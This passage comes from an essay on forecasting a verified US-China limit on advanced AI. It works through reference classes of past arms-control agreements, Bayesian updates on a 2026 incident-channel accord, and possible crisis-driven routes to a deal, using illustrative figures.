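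A chain of probabilities can also leave out another route to the same result. The Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues assumed that Washington had no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements and that Beijing couldn't accept verification. Taken literally, these assumptions give the first two steps a probability of zero, but the paper saw a crisis as the most likely route to an agreement.

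The expert panel's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how likely a crisis is to lead to a verified limit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert thought there was a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If such an event did happen, there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031, which makes the chance of one by 2031 roughly 16%. If one in five such events led to a verified limit, a figure invented here for illustration, the crisis route would contribute about 3% to the chance of a limit.

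This should not simply be added to the 5.0%, because that estimate may already include crises. The threshold also poorly matches the kind of event that would change policy. A crash caused by faulty software could kill 50 people without making either government worry about superintelligence. The incidents of July 2026 alarmed Washington even though they killed nobody.

It is best for forecasters not to give any outcome a probability of zero, because no later evidence can raise it. For decades, the Soviet Union could fairly have been described as unable to accept verification, but in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases.

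### Choosing the past cases

A forecast can also start from how often similar things have happened. The set of past cases is called a reference class, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. If agreements happen at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one within three years is 1 − e^(−3r). The table applies this formula to several plausible classes.

| Reference class | Agreements | Years | Rate per year | Chance within three years |
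|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control anywhere since 1713 | About 225 | About 310 | 0.7 | 88% |
| American-Soviet limits on nuclear weapons or tests, 1949–1991 | Signed on 6 occasions | 42 | 0.14 | 35% |
| The same two countries, 1949–1971 | Signed on 1 occasion | 22 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Bilateral arms limits between the United States and China since 1979 | 0 | 47 | 0.02 | 6% |

The last row needs an adjustment, because a rate based on no agreements in 47 years would be zero, implying that one can never happen. A standard fix adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1/49, or about 2% a year.

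The first class is too broad, since the chance that any two or more states sign an arms control agreement is weak evidence about whether the United States and China will. Choosing between the other two is harder. The Cold War class has rivals that feared a common catastrophe, but the years before 1972 may be a better guide to early AI diplomacy than the years after the superpowers had learned to negotiate. The American-Chinese class has the right countries, but for much of the period it covers, their nuclear arsenals were very unequal and Beijing saw little reason to accept limits.

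The US-China class is the best starting point of the four because it reflects how the two countries have behaved. A forecaster could reasonably adjust its 6% figure upwards, since both governments now talk about losing control of AI, or downwards, since verified limits on AI would be harder to achieve than many past limits on weapons. The adjustment is a matter of judgement, but the forecaster should at least choose the class before seeing its figure, because someone who already expects a deal can find a reason to prefer the class with the 35% figure.

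### What a modest accord adds

The September accord is evidence about the rivalry, so a forecaster should update on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a modest accord had a 0.8 chance of happening if the rivalry was a trust game and 0.5 if racing dominated. Someone who began with 30% credence in the trust game multiplies each credence by the chance of the evidence:

- Trust game: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
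- Racing dominates: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The new credence in the trust game is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 41%. The chance of a signed, verified limit becomes

0.59 × 1.8% + 0.41 × 12.5% = 6.2%

compared with 5.0% before. The rise is small because governments that intend to race may still want a way to warn each other, as the superpowers did when they set up their hotline. If a forecaster thought that racing governments had only a 0.1 chance of reaching a modest accord, the estimate would double to 10%, but the hotline is a good reason to reject that assumption.

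Headlines make it easy to overestimate how much has changed. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) is accurately titled but easy to misread, while CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the result more plainly. A forecaster who counted this channel as the limit they had been forecasting would raise their probability from 5.0% to 100%.

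Bad news should also count, such as the apparent lack of any announcement about the dialogue session due in November. If the chance of such silence is 0.5 when racing dominates and 0.3 in a trust game, the estimate falls from 6.2% to 4.9%, slightly below its level before the summit.

Access for inspectors would be much stronger evidence. Suppose that, after the September accord, both governments let each other's inspectors into one large data centre. If this had a 0.3 chance in a trust game but only a 0.03 chance if racing dominated, credence in the trust game would rise from 41% to 87%. Access would also make verification more likely. If verification then had a 0.9 chance under both views, the chance of a signed limit would be about 20%.

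The absence of a deal, by contrast, would barely help settle which view is right. The chance of no signed limit before 2030 is 98.2% under the racing view and 87.5% under the trust-game view. If no limit were signed by then, a forecaster who had started with 30% credence in the trust-game view would still have 28%.
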